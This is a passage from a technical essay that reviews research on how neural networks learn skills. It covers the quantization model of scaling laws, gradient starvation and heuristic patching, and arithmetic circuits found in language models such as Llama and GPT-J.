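1. Prediction breaks down into discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which ones it has.
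2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequencies with which examples call for the quanta follow a power law.

If the quanta are ranked from most to least used, the share of examples that need the k-th one is

p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

where α is a positive number that depends on the data. Suppose each example needs exactly one quantum, and learning it lowers the loss on that example from b to a. A network with the first n quanta then has a loss above the minimum, a, only on examples that need a later one. Adding up the shares of all the later quanta gives

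loss − a ∝ n^(−α)

With α = 0.5, the most common quantum serves 38% of examples and the hundredth serves about one in 2,600.

| Quanta learned | Examples that need a quantum the network lacks |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.77% |

Ten times as many quanta cut the remaining loss by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of 10.

Michaud and colleagues turn this into a law for model size by assuming that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. The number of quanta a network can hold is then proportional to its parameter count N, so the remaining loss is proportional to N^(−α). *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) shows that the law still holds approximately if the number of parameters per quantum varies at random around the same average.

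For training time, they assume that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, and so proportional to k^(α+1). In S steps a network learns a number of quanta proportional to S^(1/(α+1)), which gives

loss − a ∝ S^(−α/(α+1))

With α = 0.5, a network trained for ten times as many steps learns 4.6 times as many quanta, and its remaining loss falls by a factor of 2.2. Loss falls with the same exponent as the number of distinct training examples grows, if the network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum. In this version, model size and data limit learning separately. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a joint law in which the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique data is available.

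The third hypothesis is an assumption about the data. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) traces a possible origin of the power law to the statistics of language, starting from the power law in word frequencies. Whether the long tail of skills exists in the world itself is a separate question.

### A test with 500 parity tasks

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on data built to satisfy its assumptions. Each input had 500 control bits, only one of which was on, followed by 100 random bits. The control bit that was on determined which three random bits mattered, and the answer was their parity. The frequencies of the 500 subtasks, one for each control bit, followed a power law with α = 0.4.

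On each subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of the subtasks' frequency, so the average loss fell smoothly. Larger networks and larger training sets also increased the number of subtasks solved, rather than gradually improving performance on all of them.

The exponents fitted less well. A subtask that was ten times as rare took about 6.5 times as long to learn, instead of the predicted ten, and the exponent for training steps was 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. The exponent for model size was below α when α was small and above it when α was large. So smooth scaling can arise from discrete skills, but the assumption that learning time is inversely proportional to a subtask's frequency is wrong even on this task.

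### Looking for quanta in language models

The results for real language models were less clear. Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a set of models of different sizes trained on the same text. In the six smaller models, the loss followed a power law in model size with exponent 0.083. The seventh and largest didn't fit the curve, so they left it out.

If α really is 0.083, a model that had learned the million most common quanta would still lack the one it needed for about 30% of predictions. Halving the remaining loss would take over 4,000 times as many quanta.

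They also tracked the loss on individual tokens, the words and word fragments that the models predict. For some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, as it should under the theory when a prediction depends on a single quantum. For most tokens it fell at several sizes. The theory can explain this if those predictions use several quanta, but with enough quanta it could explain almost any smooth curve. There was only one training run per size, so some of the sudden drops could also be noise.

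To find the quanta, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted correctly with more than 90% confidence. They calculated the gradient of the loss for each token, then grouped tokens with similar gradients, because training on two predictions made by the same part of the network should change the same weights.

Many of the groups made sense. One contained continuations of number sequences. In a second model, trained on children's stories, one group contained predictions of "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained predictions of commas after phrases such as "a few moments later". Most groups in the Pythia model contained predictions of a single token, but usually for a coherent reason.

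The sizes of the groups should follow the same power law as the quanta. Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of −1.24, against an expected −1.08, and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But when they tried the method on the parity tasks, where the true slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. That error of about 0.3 is larger than the 0.16 gap between the measured and expected slopes, so we can't conclude much from the gap. They call the match with theory tentative, and think their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns is discrete.

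### Skills that compete for the same updates

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, question the assumption that networks learn each skill independently. They trained a network on two parity tasks, one of which appeared a tenth as often as the other. If the network learned them independently, the rarer task should have taken ten times as long, but it took only about twice as long. Rapid progress on it began just after the network had finished learning the common one, a pattern they call the domino effect.

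Their geometry model explains it by giving each skill a direction in parameter space. The network's level of skill is how far its weights have moved in that direction. Under plain gradient descent, the gradients for different skills add up, so a rare skill makes slow but steady progress. The optimiser SignGD moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the gradient's sign, which determines whether the weight goes up or down. While the common skill has a much larger gradient, it determines nearly every sign, and the rare skill hardly moves. Once the network has learned the common skill, the rare one determines the signs and progresses at full speed. Adam, the optimiser in most of the experiments above, falls between plain gradient descent and SignGD.

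A simpler version, the resource model, treats the updates as a shared budget. If uᵢ is the part of skill i that the network has yet to learn, then

duᵢ/dt ∝ −pᵢuᵢ / (Σ pⱼuⱼ + N₀)

where N₀ stands for wasted updates. It follows that uᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is the same for every skill at any given time. When 1% of a common skill is left to learn, 10% is left of a skill with half its frequency, and 63% of one with a tenth. Skills therefore overlap in training unless their frequencies differ greatly.

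The domino model is the limiting case in which the periods when different skills are learned don't overlap at all. Each skill takes the same time to learn, so the number learned is proportional to the number of training steps. Liu and colleagues define α as 1 more than Michaud and colleagues do, so the table lists their values converted to the definition used above.

| Model | Time until the k-th skill is learned | Exponent for training steps | Cut in remaining loss from ten times the steps, α = 0.5 |
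|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | ∝ k^(α+1) | α/(α+1) | 2.2 times |
| Domino | ∝ k | α | 3.2 times |

On the 500 parity tasks, the best Adam settings mostly gave exponents between the two predictions. Published results for language models are also inconclusive. Fits to DeepMind's Chinchilla models give an exponent of 0.34 for size. From this, the quantization model predicts an exponent of 0.25 for data, and the domino model predicts 0.34. The original paper reported a data exponent of 0.28, but a later reanalysis found 0.37.

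The competition matters for Pope's argument that gradient descent favours general circuits because more examples reinforce them. With an optimiser closer to SignGD, frequency still determines which skill is learned first, but rare skills follow soon after. Narrow skills would then accumulate faster than one would expect from the number of examples that use them.

Liu and colleagues also studied networks with more skills than parameters, where the skill directions have to overlap. Learning a common skill can then help or harm a rare one. When the k-th skill had a frequency proportional to 1/k, the geometry model gave a size exponent of about 0.34, the same as Chinchilla's, while the quantization and domino models both predict zero. The match with Chinchilla may be a coincidence, since the simulation had only 1,000 artificial skills, but the difference between the models shows that the exponent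 depends on more than skill frequencies.

### Skills that build on other skills

Some skills are also much easier to learn once a network has others. Liu and colleagues trained a network on three tasks: the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. It began to learn the third as soon as it had mastered the first two. When they replaced the third task with the parity of four unrelated bits, the network learned the new task much later. So the network must have made some use of the two-bit parities to compute the four-bit one.

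In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for such dependence in language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They built 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or writing a word in capitals, and 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They recorded when each model first reached 80% accuracy on each task.

The models learned skills in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models, even though they came from four families with different training data. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came late. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one part, and in 3 before both. The similarity between models largely disappeared when the threshold for emergence was a share of each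 model's own best score.

This is good evidence for a common order but weaker evidence for reuse. A model that learned "RUNNING" from scratch would probably also get it right later than "running", because there is more to get wrong. The checkpoints were also about 20 billion tokens apart, and "no earlier" includes ties, where both skills first appear at the same checkpoint.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add dependence to the theory. They approximate the time needed to learn a quantum as

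time ∝ κ / p

where p is the share of examples that need it and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the network already has. Computing x⁸ directly may be hard, for example, but it is easy for a network that can already square numbers and apply the result again.

They tested this on a tree of parity tasks in which each child's answer combined its parent's answer with one more parity. A network could learn the parent first and reuse it, or learn the child directly from the input. When examples of the child were 1.1 times as common as examples of the parent, the network learned parents first. When examples of the child were five times as common, it learned most children first, and its loss looked more like that of a network with a separate solution for each task.

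Suppose, for example, that the parent has difficulty 1 and the child, learned directly, has difficulty 4. If the parent's only learning signal comes from its own examples, the network learns the parent first unless the child is more than four times as common, in which case learning the child directly is quicker. The same functions can therefore lead to a deep structure with shared parts or a flat one without them, depending only on how often each function appears in the data. However, the evidence comes from learning order and loss curves over three runs, not from inspecting the circuits.

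### Many skills need not be shallow

Learning is piecemeal in the quantization model, but the pieces need not be shallow. Michaud and colleagues define a quantum so that it may retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm. Each of their parity subtasks has 2^100 possible inputs, and the network correctly solved essentially all the inputs they tested, most of which it could never have seen in training. A network that solves all 500 subtasks has learned 500 compact algorithms, by the definition used here.

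*The Heuristics Hypothesis* also depends on the claim that each piece is a simple, local rule. Frequencies and scaling exponents can't establish this. Neither can the groups of similar gradients, because they show where a model uses the same weights but not what it computes with them. Predicting "time" after "Once upon a" is presumably a shallow association, but a model could produce a group of continued number sequences using either a procedure for adding one or a stored list of which number follows which.

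The model also takes the list of quanta as given and assumes that learning adds to it. But the dispute is partly about whether training merges separate rules into one. The earlier list of 113 rules for addition modulo 113, one for each first number, could count as 113 quanta, or the general procedure could count as a single quantum, and the quantization model gives no way to choose.

Suppose the first numbers appear with power-law frequencies and α = 0.5. A network that has learned the 50 most common rules is right on 96% of examples, so only the other 4% still produce a large error that could drive it towards the general procedure. If it continues rule by rule, the remaining cases will improve one at a time, in order of frequency, whereas they should all improve at about the same time if it merges the rules. The 500 parity tasks couldn't reveal such a merger, because Michaud and colleagues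 chose the relevant bits at random for each subtask, so there was no common rule to find.

A power law in the loss doesn't show that a network learns separate skills, because a theory without them also produces one. *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks* (Gokhale, 2023) describes training as a series of moves from one complete algorithm to another, and derives scaling laws from random walks between these algorithms. Gokhale calls every such algorithm a "heuristic model", even one that is always right, so the term doesn't imply shallowness. In this theory a new algorithm can replace the old one entirely, as in grokking, whereas in the quantization model, training only adds skills.

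Minniti and colleagues tested this more directly by training transformers to write numbers out in English, a task that has a short general procedure. The training set contained 300 numbers of up to six digits. An ordinary ten-layer transformer got 84.9% of the test numbers right, but only 61.7% of those with zeros in the middle, such as 3002. It had learned much of the procedure but missed a part that few of its training examples required.

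They then wrote a short program for the task and trained a separate model to follow its 20 steps. When they used that model's internal signals as extra training targets for the same kind of transformer, accuracy rose to 94.7% overall and 89.0% on numbers with zeros in the middle. The transformer could therefore represent a more complete procedure than it had learned from ordinary training. But few examples contained such zeros, so the data may have been as much of an obstacle as gradient descent.

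## How a working heuristic starves others of gradient

An example often has several features that each predict its answer. Once a network has learned one of them, the example produces much less gradient for learning the others. In the quantization model, by contrast, learning one skill doesn't reduce the training signal for another.

### Why fitted examples stop teaching

With cross-entropy, the gradient of an example's loss with respect to each logit is

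gradient = predicted probability − label

where the label is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. If the network gives the right answer a probability near zero, the gradient on its logit is close to −1, the full pull. At 50% the gradient is −0.5, and at 99% it is −0.01, a hundredth of the full pull.

With two possible answers, the size of the pull is 1/(1 + e^m), where the margin m is the right answer's logit minus the other's. Each extra unit of margin makes the pull about 2.7 times weaker, so in a simple model the margin grows like the logarithm of training time. Training ten times as long adds only about 2.3 to the margin. The pull reaches zero only through rounding.

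Every weight gets its gradient through the logits. Once a heuristic predicts an example correctly and confidently, the gradient from that example shrinks for all weights, including those of features that have not yet contributed to the prediction.

### From rare features to weak ones

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In their model, every example of one class contains feature A, and a fraction q of those examples also contain feature B. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either feature identifies the class whenever it is present.

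All of the class's examples strengthen A, while only a share q strengthen B. Those are also the examples with the weakest pull, because both features raise their margin. B's contribution to the logit therefore stays below q times A's. When the network reaches confidence 1 − δ on examples with A alone, its confidence on an example with B alone is at most

1 / (1 + (δ/(1 − δ))^q)

If B occurs in a tenth of the examples and the network is 99.99% confident about A, it is at most 72% confident about B. If B occurs in one example in a hundred, the limit is 52%, hardly better than guessing.

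Rarity alone would hinder the learning of B far less. If B occurred in just as many examples but never together with A, a linear version of the model with one weight per feature would be about 99.9% confident about B by the same point in training, because those examples would keep producing a large gradient until the model had used B to fit them.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a network to tell cats from dogs after brightening every dog picture and darkening every cat picture. It classified all the altered test pictures correctly but only 43.2% of the originals, so it clearly relied on brightness. But brightness is much simpler than an animal's shape, so the experiment can't distinguish gradient starvation from a preference for simple features.

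Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, showed that the starved feature doesn't have to be rare. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points arranged in interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary that followed the crescents. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser didn't restore the curve.

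Their analysis explains this for a network in the lazy regime. After training with weight decay of strength λ, the weights, measured from their starting values, are

θ = (1/λ) Σ aᵢyᵢ∇f(xᵢ)

where aᵢ is the pull that example i still has, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1) and ∇f(xᵢ) is its list of fixed features. What the network has learned is thus a sum over the examples, weighted by their remaining pulls. If one feature becomes stronger, the margins of the examples it helps with go up and their pulls go down. A second feature that depends on the same examples then ends up with a smaller response. Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation this way and prove that it occurs for two slightly overlapping features of unequal strength.

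A feature can also be slow to learn without being starved. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) uses the term for transformers in which the loss curves more steeply along syntactic directions than semantic ones, so syntax dominates the gradient. But in the paper's quadratic approximation, plain gradient descent reduces the error in each direction independently, so the network would learn semantics just as slowly if it had nothing to learn about syntax.

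### Penalising large logits

Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the logits:

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/2) Σ (logit)²

A network can lower the loss on a difficult example by relying more on a feature it already has or by learning a new one. Relying more on the old feature also raises the logits of examples the network already gets right, which increases the penalty.

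In the lazy analysis, the interaction between features cancels out. Each example's margin m settles where the gradient of its loss balances that of the penalty, 1/(1 + e^m) = λm. With λ = 0.01, this gives a margin of about 3.4 and a confidence of 97%, whichever features the example contains.

| Test | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with the logit penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, with the colours mostly reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
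| Blond or dark hair, least accurate group | 40.4% | 83.2% |
| Photographs altered to mislead the network | 30.1% | 67.7% |

On the coloured digits, colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. The penalty helped the network learn shape, but the network still learned the colour heuristic. On blank coloured images, the penalised network scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network, but it was much less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present.

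The gains in the table are probably too large. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned the digit experiment on the test environment. For hair colour, Puli, Zhang and colleagues got 72.8% from ordinary training after tuning its learning rate and weight decay, against 81.4% with the logit penalty (*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, 2023). This better baseline reduces the gain from 43 points to about 9.

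### The patching argument

Starvation suggests a general reason to expect heuristics to accumulate:

1. Heuristics form before the general rule.
2. They lower the loss on the cases they cover.
3. The remaining gradient comes only from the cases they miss.
4. Adding a patch for those cases is easier than learning the general rule.
5. Once the patches fit the remaining cases, too little gradient is left to replace the collection.

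Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that the order in which a model learns things also matters. Because a language model trains on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, it needs arithmetic for calculus before its general arithmetic is good enough to use. Training therefore favours separate arithmetic heuristics for calculus. Unifying these with the general arithmetic later would probably take a lot of data or compute, if it is possible at all.

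Starvation protects whatever fits the data first, so a general rule that formed early would starve heuristics and memorised answers in the same way. Both papers on starvation suggest that it may help networks generalise by keeping them from learning the quirks of individual examples. The argument therefore needs an independent reason to expect heuristics to form first, such as that they have fewer parts that must work together.

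The third premise is only half right at the start of training. As in Qiu and colleagues' analysis, a network that relies on a heuristic with 90% accuracy still has some error on every example. Out of 1,000 examples, the error averages 0.1 on the 900 that the heuristic covers and 0.9 on the 100 exceptions, so each group contributes 90 to the gradient. The general rule would improve all 1,000 predictions, so it receives the full 180, while a patch for the exceptions receives only 90.

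This advantage disappears once patches have fitted the exceptions. When the network gets every example right with 99% confidence, the total pull is 10, down from 500 when it was guessing. So the general rule has to make its progress before the patches are complete, and the outcome depends largely on the fourth premise.

### What fills the gaps

Puli and colleagues tested this with a linear model that had 300 inputs. The first input always gave the right label. The second matched the label in only 90% of the 1,000 training examples but was ten times as large, and the other 298 were random noise. The general rule needed only one weight, on the first input, but the model relied on the heuristic, the second input, and used the noise to fit the exceptions. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the heuristic held and about 30% of the time when it didn't, even after 50,000 epochs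 and with a training loss of around 10⁻⁹.

They attribute this to margin maximisation rather than starvation. Reaching a margin of 1 takes a weight of 1 on the reliable input alone, but only 0.1 on the larger input, which gives a squared norm of 0.01. Each exception must then be corrected by 2, from −1 to +1. With k exceptions and d noise inputs, weights spread over the noise can do this at a squared norm of roughly 4k/d. Ten exceptions and 10,000 noise inputs add 0.004, so the heuristic with its corrections has a squared norm of about 0.014, compared with 1 for the rule that uses only the reliable input.

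The general rule becomes the most efficient way to handle the exceptions only when there are nearly 2,500 of them, by this rough estimate. The number is probably lower in practice, because the noise weights also disturb the other examples.

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, describe a case where training can't use this kind of patch. Their small networks received many irrelevant inputs, and the hardest examples depended on a combination of four factors. Accuracy on those examples stayed near 50% with all twenty optimiser configurations they tried. Freezing the first-layer weights attached to the irrelevant inputs raised it to 68–71% for the three main optimisers. Masking the same inputs after training didn't help, so the damage happened during training.

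This task had no misleading heuristic, so the most likely competitor was memorisation, although Zhang and Liu don't establish the mechanism. In another of their tasks, performance on the hardest examples stayed near chance even after they removed every distracting input. Blocking the patches doesn't make a rule learnable if it is too hard for other reasons.

Patches can also lead to real generalisation. In *The Heuristic Core* (2024), Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen studied BERT, an early language model, further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A common heuristic is to answer yes if the sentences share most of their words. This fails on pairs like "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor", which share every word but differ in meaning. Accuracy on ordinary examples levelled off early, while accuracy on such exceptions began to rise much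 later.

Bhaskar and colleagues looked for smaller parts of the network that gave nearly the same answers as the whole. Nine attention heads appeared in all of these parts, including those that failed on the exceptions. Several of the nine matched repeated words. As the network began to handle the exceptions, it needed more heads, and removing the original nine made it much worse at handling those cases. The later heads evidently used the output of the heuristic ones.

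This supports the claim that training adds to heuristics instead of replacing them. Some of the smaller parts handled one kind of exception but not another, as separate patches would. But the additions also worked on sentences outside the training data, so a growing collection of heuristics need not stay shallow.

### Whether the remaining signal is enough

The fifth premise is the weakest, because a small gradient is not zero. A total pull of 10 from 1,000 examples equals the full pull of ten examples, and training may continue for a very long time. Adam also divides each gradient by its recent size, so when all the gradients shrink together, the updates shrink much less, and the direction of the remaining gradient matters more than its size.

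Grokking shows that a network can change its solution after it has fitted the training data. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on division modulo 97 with weight decay. It fitted its training data in under 1,000 steps but generalised only after about 79,000. They then trained a second network to reconstruct the transformer's activations, and penalised the transformer for activations that the second network reconstructed badly. The penalty's training signal doesn't depend on wrong answers, so it continues after the examples are fitted. The penalty made grokking more than 10 times faster than ordinary training with weight decay, and more than 100 times faster without weight decay. A lack of useful signal probably caused part of the delay, although the penalty also favours regular activations, which may suit this task especially well.

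Weight decay also keeps acting after the loss has fallen, but it helps the general rule only if the rule needs a smaller norm than the patched heuristic. The rule does seem to need a smaller norm for modular addition with enough data. In Puli and colleagues' example, the heuristic has the smaller norm, and they found that a weight penalty didn't stop the model from relying on it.

### Losses and data that weaken starvation

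Squared error increases when an output overshoots its target, so a network can't keep lowering the loss by becoming more confident. At zero loss, every example has the same margin. Puli and colleagues prove that in their task, a linear model with equal margins on all examples uses only the reliable input, provided there are more examples than inputs. Using a heuristic that sometimes fails would make the margins unequal.

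Squared error doesn't prevent starvation if both features are always right. If one feature is ten times as large as the other, its weight gets ten times the gradient and each unit of that weight has ten times the effect, so the larger feature ends up supplying about 99% of the output. The hinge loss doesn't prevent starvation either. Its gradient stays at full strength until an example's margin reaches 1 and then drops to zero, so the example contributes nothing to learning whatever the network hasn't learned by then.

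Puli and colleagues interpret the logit penalty as another way to equalise margins. They tested it alongside three other losses that discourage large margins, using two image datasets and one dataset of online comments. All four improved accuracy on the worst-performing group, in most cases by between 5 and 10 points. Large learning rates and strong weight decay sometimes had a similar effect, apparently because they kept the margins from growing.

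Giving each source of information its own loss also helps. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) measured gradients in networks that combine several kinds of data about connected items. With only a shared loss, the dominant kind of data quickly reduced the error, and the gradient for images, the weaker kind, faded early. Adding a loss that didn't depend on the shared prediction sustained the gradient for images.

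Starvation is weak when the competing features mostly occur in different examples. It is also weak when the heuristic fails often, as in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, provided the failures are hard to memorise. Otherwise the network can memorise them instead of learning the general rule.

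## Heuristics that training leaves separate

If patches block general rules, as the patching argument holds, trained networks should contain separate rules for cases that one rule could handle. Arithmetic is a good place to look for them because it has known compact algorithms, such as the column-and-carry procedure children learn for adding numbers of any length.

### A bag of heuristics in arithmetic

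Nikankin and colleagues gave arithmetic prompts such as "226 − 68 =" to four language models with no extra training in arithmetic: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts covered all four basic operations, and each number was small enough to be a single token.

To find which components mattered, they replaced one component's activation with its activation from a different calculation and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the last position, and neurons from layer 16 onwards produced the answer. This circuit reproduced 96% of the full model's performance. It needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the neurons in each layer.

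They then compared each neuron's activity with a list of simple rules:

- **Range:** one of the numbers, or the result, lies between two bounds.
- **Remainder:** a number or the result leaves a given remainder, such as 2 on division by 5.
- **Digits:** a number or the result has a given digit in a given place.
- **Equal numbers:** the two numbers are the same.
- **Several results:** the answer to a division is one of a few unrelated values.

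A neuron matched a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the prompts that activated the neuron most. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons matched at least one rule.

On this account, each neuron slightly raises the scores of many answers, and the correct answer ends up with the highest total. For 226 − 68, a neuron for results between 150 and 180 raises the scores of 31 answers. A neuron for results ending in 8 also raises three of those, and of those three, a neuron for results with 5 in the tens place raises only 158.

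Removing all the neurons that matched a given rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that rule covers by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. This shows that the neurons matter, but not what share of accuracy the heuristics explain. The 96% figure doesn't show that share either, because it is for the whole circuit, including neurons that matched no rule.

When Llama3-8B got a calculation wrong, more heuristic neurons matched it, on average, than when it got one right, but together they gave the correct answer slightly less support. The model's errors therefore don't seem to come from a lack of matching heuristics.

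Nikankin and colleagues tracked when the heuristics appeared in Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic performance, to the end of training at step 143,000. The final heuristics developed gradually. At each checkpoint, the heuristics that would last to the end accounted for an average of 79% of all the heuristics' contribution to accuracy. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer cut accuracy almost to zero at every checkpoint, so the model does not seem to have relied on another mechanism first.

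That is weak evidence that early heuristics persist. The fully trained Pythia model got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right with numbers up to 300, so its training shows little about how a model learns to do arithmetic well. A compact algorithm could also build up gradually, as the trigonometric circuit did in Nanda and colleagues' network.

### Addition with circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B, a close relative of a third, and reached a different conclusion. They found that the models represent a number n by its position on a line and on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The position on the circle with period 10 gives the last digit of n, and the position on the circle with period 2 shows whether n is even.

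To test this, they replaced a model's internal representation of a number with a reconstruction from the line and circles. In GPT-J, the reconstruction raised the right answer's logit by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the original activations and 3.1 for a polynomial with the same number of terms.

GPT-J appears to add in three stages. Attention heads copy both numbers to the last position, layers 14 to 18 build a representation of their sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. This process resembles the trigonometric procedure for modular addition, but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the angles. They also say GPT-J may be using other methods at the same time.

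In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced Llama-3.1-8B's addition to individual neurons. Removing 28 neurons in layer 18, or 0.2% of that layer, cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others in the layer only cut it to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on the circle for that period.

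The model uses the same neurons to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. For "six months after August" it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of its internal state from month questions into ordinary addition prompts, the model output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases.

These circles would predict the extra 100. Suppose each circle scores an answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and 14. The right answer, 14, scores a total of 6 across the six circles, and 15 scores about 3.1. But 114 also scores 6, because all six periods divide 100, so the model needs something else to distinguish 14 from 114.

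This counts against Kumar and colleagues' prediction, in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, that training leaves separate arithmetic heuristics in different contexts. Llama uses the same adder for months and hours instead of learning one for each. However, the evidence covers only one model and very easy sums, and it doesn't show how the model turns 14 into February. That step seems to be less reliable than the addition. When the model got a month question wrong, such as twenty months after October, copying the state into an addition prompt still gave the correct sum 63% of the time.

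### Whether the accounts conflict

The two accounts of adding small numbers conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that fires on even results matches a remainder rule, and its activation is also a wave with period 2. Nikankin and colleagues gave one neuron three labels: results from 240 to 270, results from 250 to 300, and results with 5 in the tens place. The last pattern repeats every 100, so a wave with period 100 could match it too.

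*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) proposes a similar reconciliation, in which each heuristic neuron may approximate a small part of a circuit that handles one digit position. This proposal is based on a small exploratory analysis.

By the test used earlier for modular addition, a collection of neurons is a compact algorithm if one short rule generates them all. Feucht and colleagues' 28 neurons come close to passing, since a period and a direction describe most of what each one does. Other neurons fit less well, such as one of Nikankin and colleagues' examples, which supports results divisible by 8 even though 8 is not one of the periods in the decimal scheme.

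The circles also explain less outside addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a generic summary of the same size captured more of what the model uses for integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation. GPT-J also adds larger numbers poorly. It got 80.5% of sums right with numbers below 100, but only 23% in Nikankin and colleagues' tests with numbers up to 300, though their barer prompts probably explain part of the difference.

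Anthropic's Claude seems to add by combining a heuristic estimate with a table of last digits. Kumar and colleagues cite a finding that it added 36 and 59 partly by estimating that the answer was around 92. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes another part of the model that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and supports answers ending in 5. Together, the estimate and the last digit give 95. A complete table of last digits needs only 100 entries, and with one the method always works if the estimate is off by less than 5. If the estimate's error grows with the numbers, the method will start to give answers that are wrong by 10.

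*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the shared circuit in Llama as a general and reliable algorithm. The circuit seems general across the tasks tested, but "reliable" is too strong, since the model answered only 82% of month questions correctly. These models probably contain a fairly compact core for small sums and additional heuristics. How much each contributes is still unclear, especially for multiplication and division.

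### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues compared networks that give the same outputs but reached them in different ways. They call a representation fractured if it splits one regularity, such as symmetry, into disconnected pieces, and entangled if unrelated features interfere with each other. In a unified factored representation, each regularity has its own mechanism and independent features stay separate.

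Their main example came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing parents from a set of 15. A small network drew each image by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour. Mutations changed the network's weights and sometimes added neurons. After many rounds of choices, one line of images led to a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues rebuilt the skull network in standard layers. They then used gradient descent to train the same architecture from new random weights to match the original's colour at every pixel, and the resulting skull looks identical to the original.

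Each neuron's activity across all the pixels is also an image, so the mechanism is unusually easy to see. In the evolved network, symmetry appeared early and persisted. All its layers together contained only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network contained many more, and symmetry appeared only in its output layer.

Changing single weights made the difference clearer. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any single weight distorted the image in a way that made no visual sense.

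The trained network still looked disordered when Kumar and colleagues examined combinations of neurons and moved the weights in random directions. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways. These tests address the objection that the trained network's disorder might appear only when one examines individual neurons.

So a compact solution existed in this architecture, and gradient descent didn't find it. But working towards a fixed target may matter more than the method. In an earlier study by Woolley and Stanley, networks evolved automatically to match a chosen Picbreeder image also ended up with more neurons and connections than the originals. People who breed images don't need a fixed target, so they can keep a symmetric pattern because they like it, long before it looks like a skull.

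A more serious objection is that drawing one image requires no generalisation. The network trains on every pixel, so it never has to use the left side of the image to predict the right. This makes the experiment poor evidence about language models, which constantly receive new inputs. But the lack of unseen inputs doesn't fully explain the result, because Varma and colleagues' networks learned a general circuit for modular addition even when they trained on every pair. Weight decay can favour a compact circuit without any unseen inputs if that circuit needs a smaller parameter norm.

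Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network to draw many skulls, which might make a shared rule for symmetry worthwhile. They accept that more data could unify a representation, but think it could also improve the loss without repairing the fractures. For example, GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things, but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 got both right. It may have learned one way to count or only covered more cases, and we can't tell which from correct answers alone.

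### Forgetting and regularity

Two papers from November 2026 test whether the difference matters and whether training can remove it. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) studied how networks lose old knowledge when they train on something new. They repeatedly trained each network on part of its inputs, first towards a variation of the original pattern and then back to the original. They measured forgetting as the error that built up on the inputs left out of this training.

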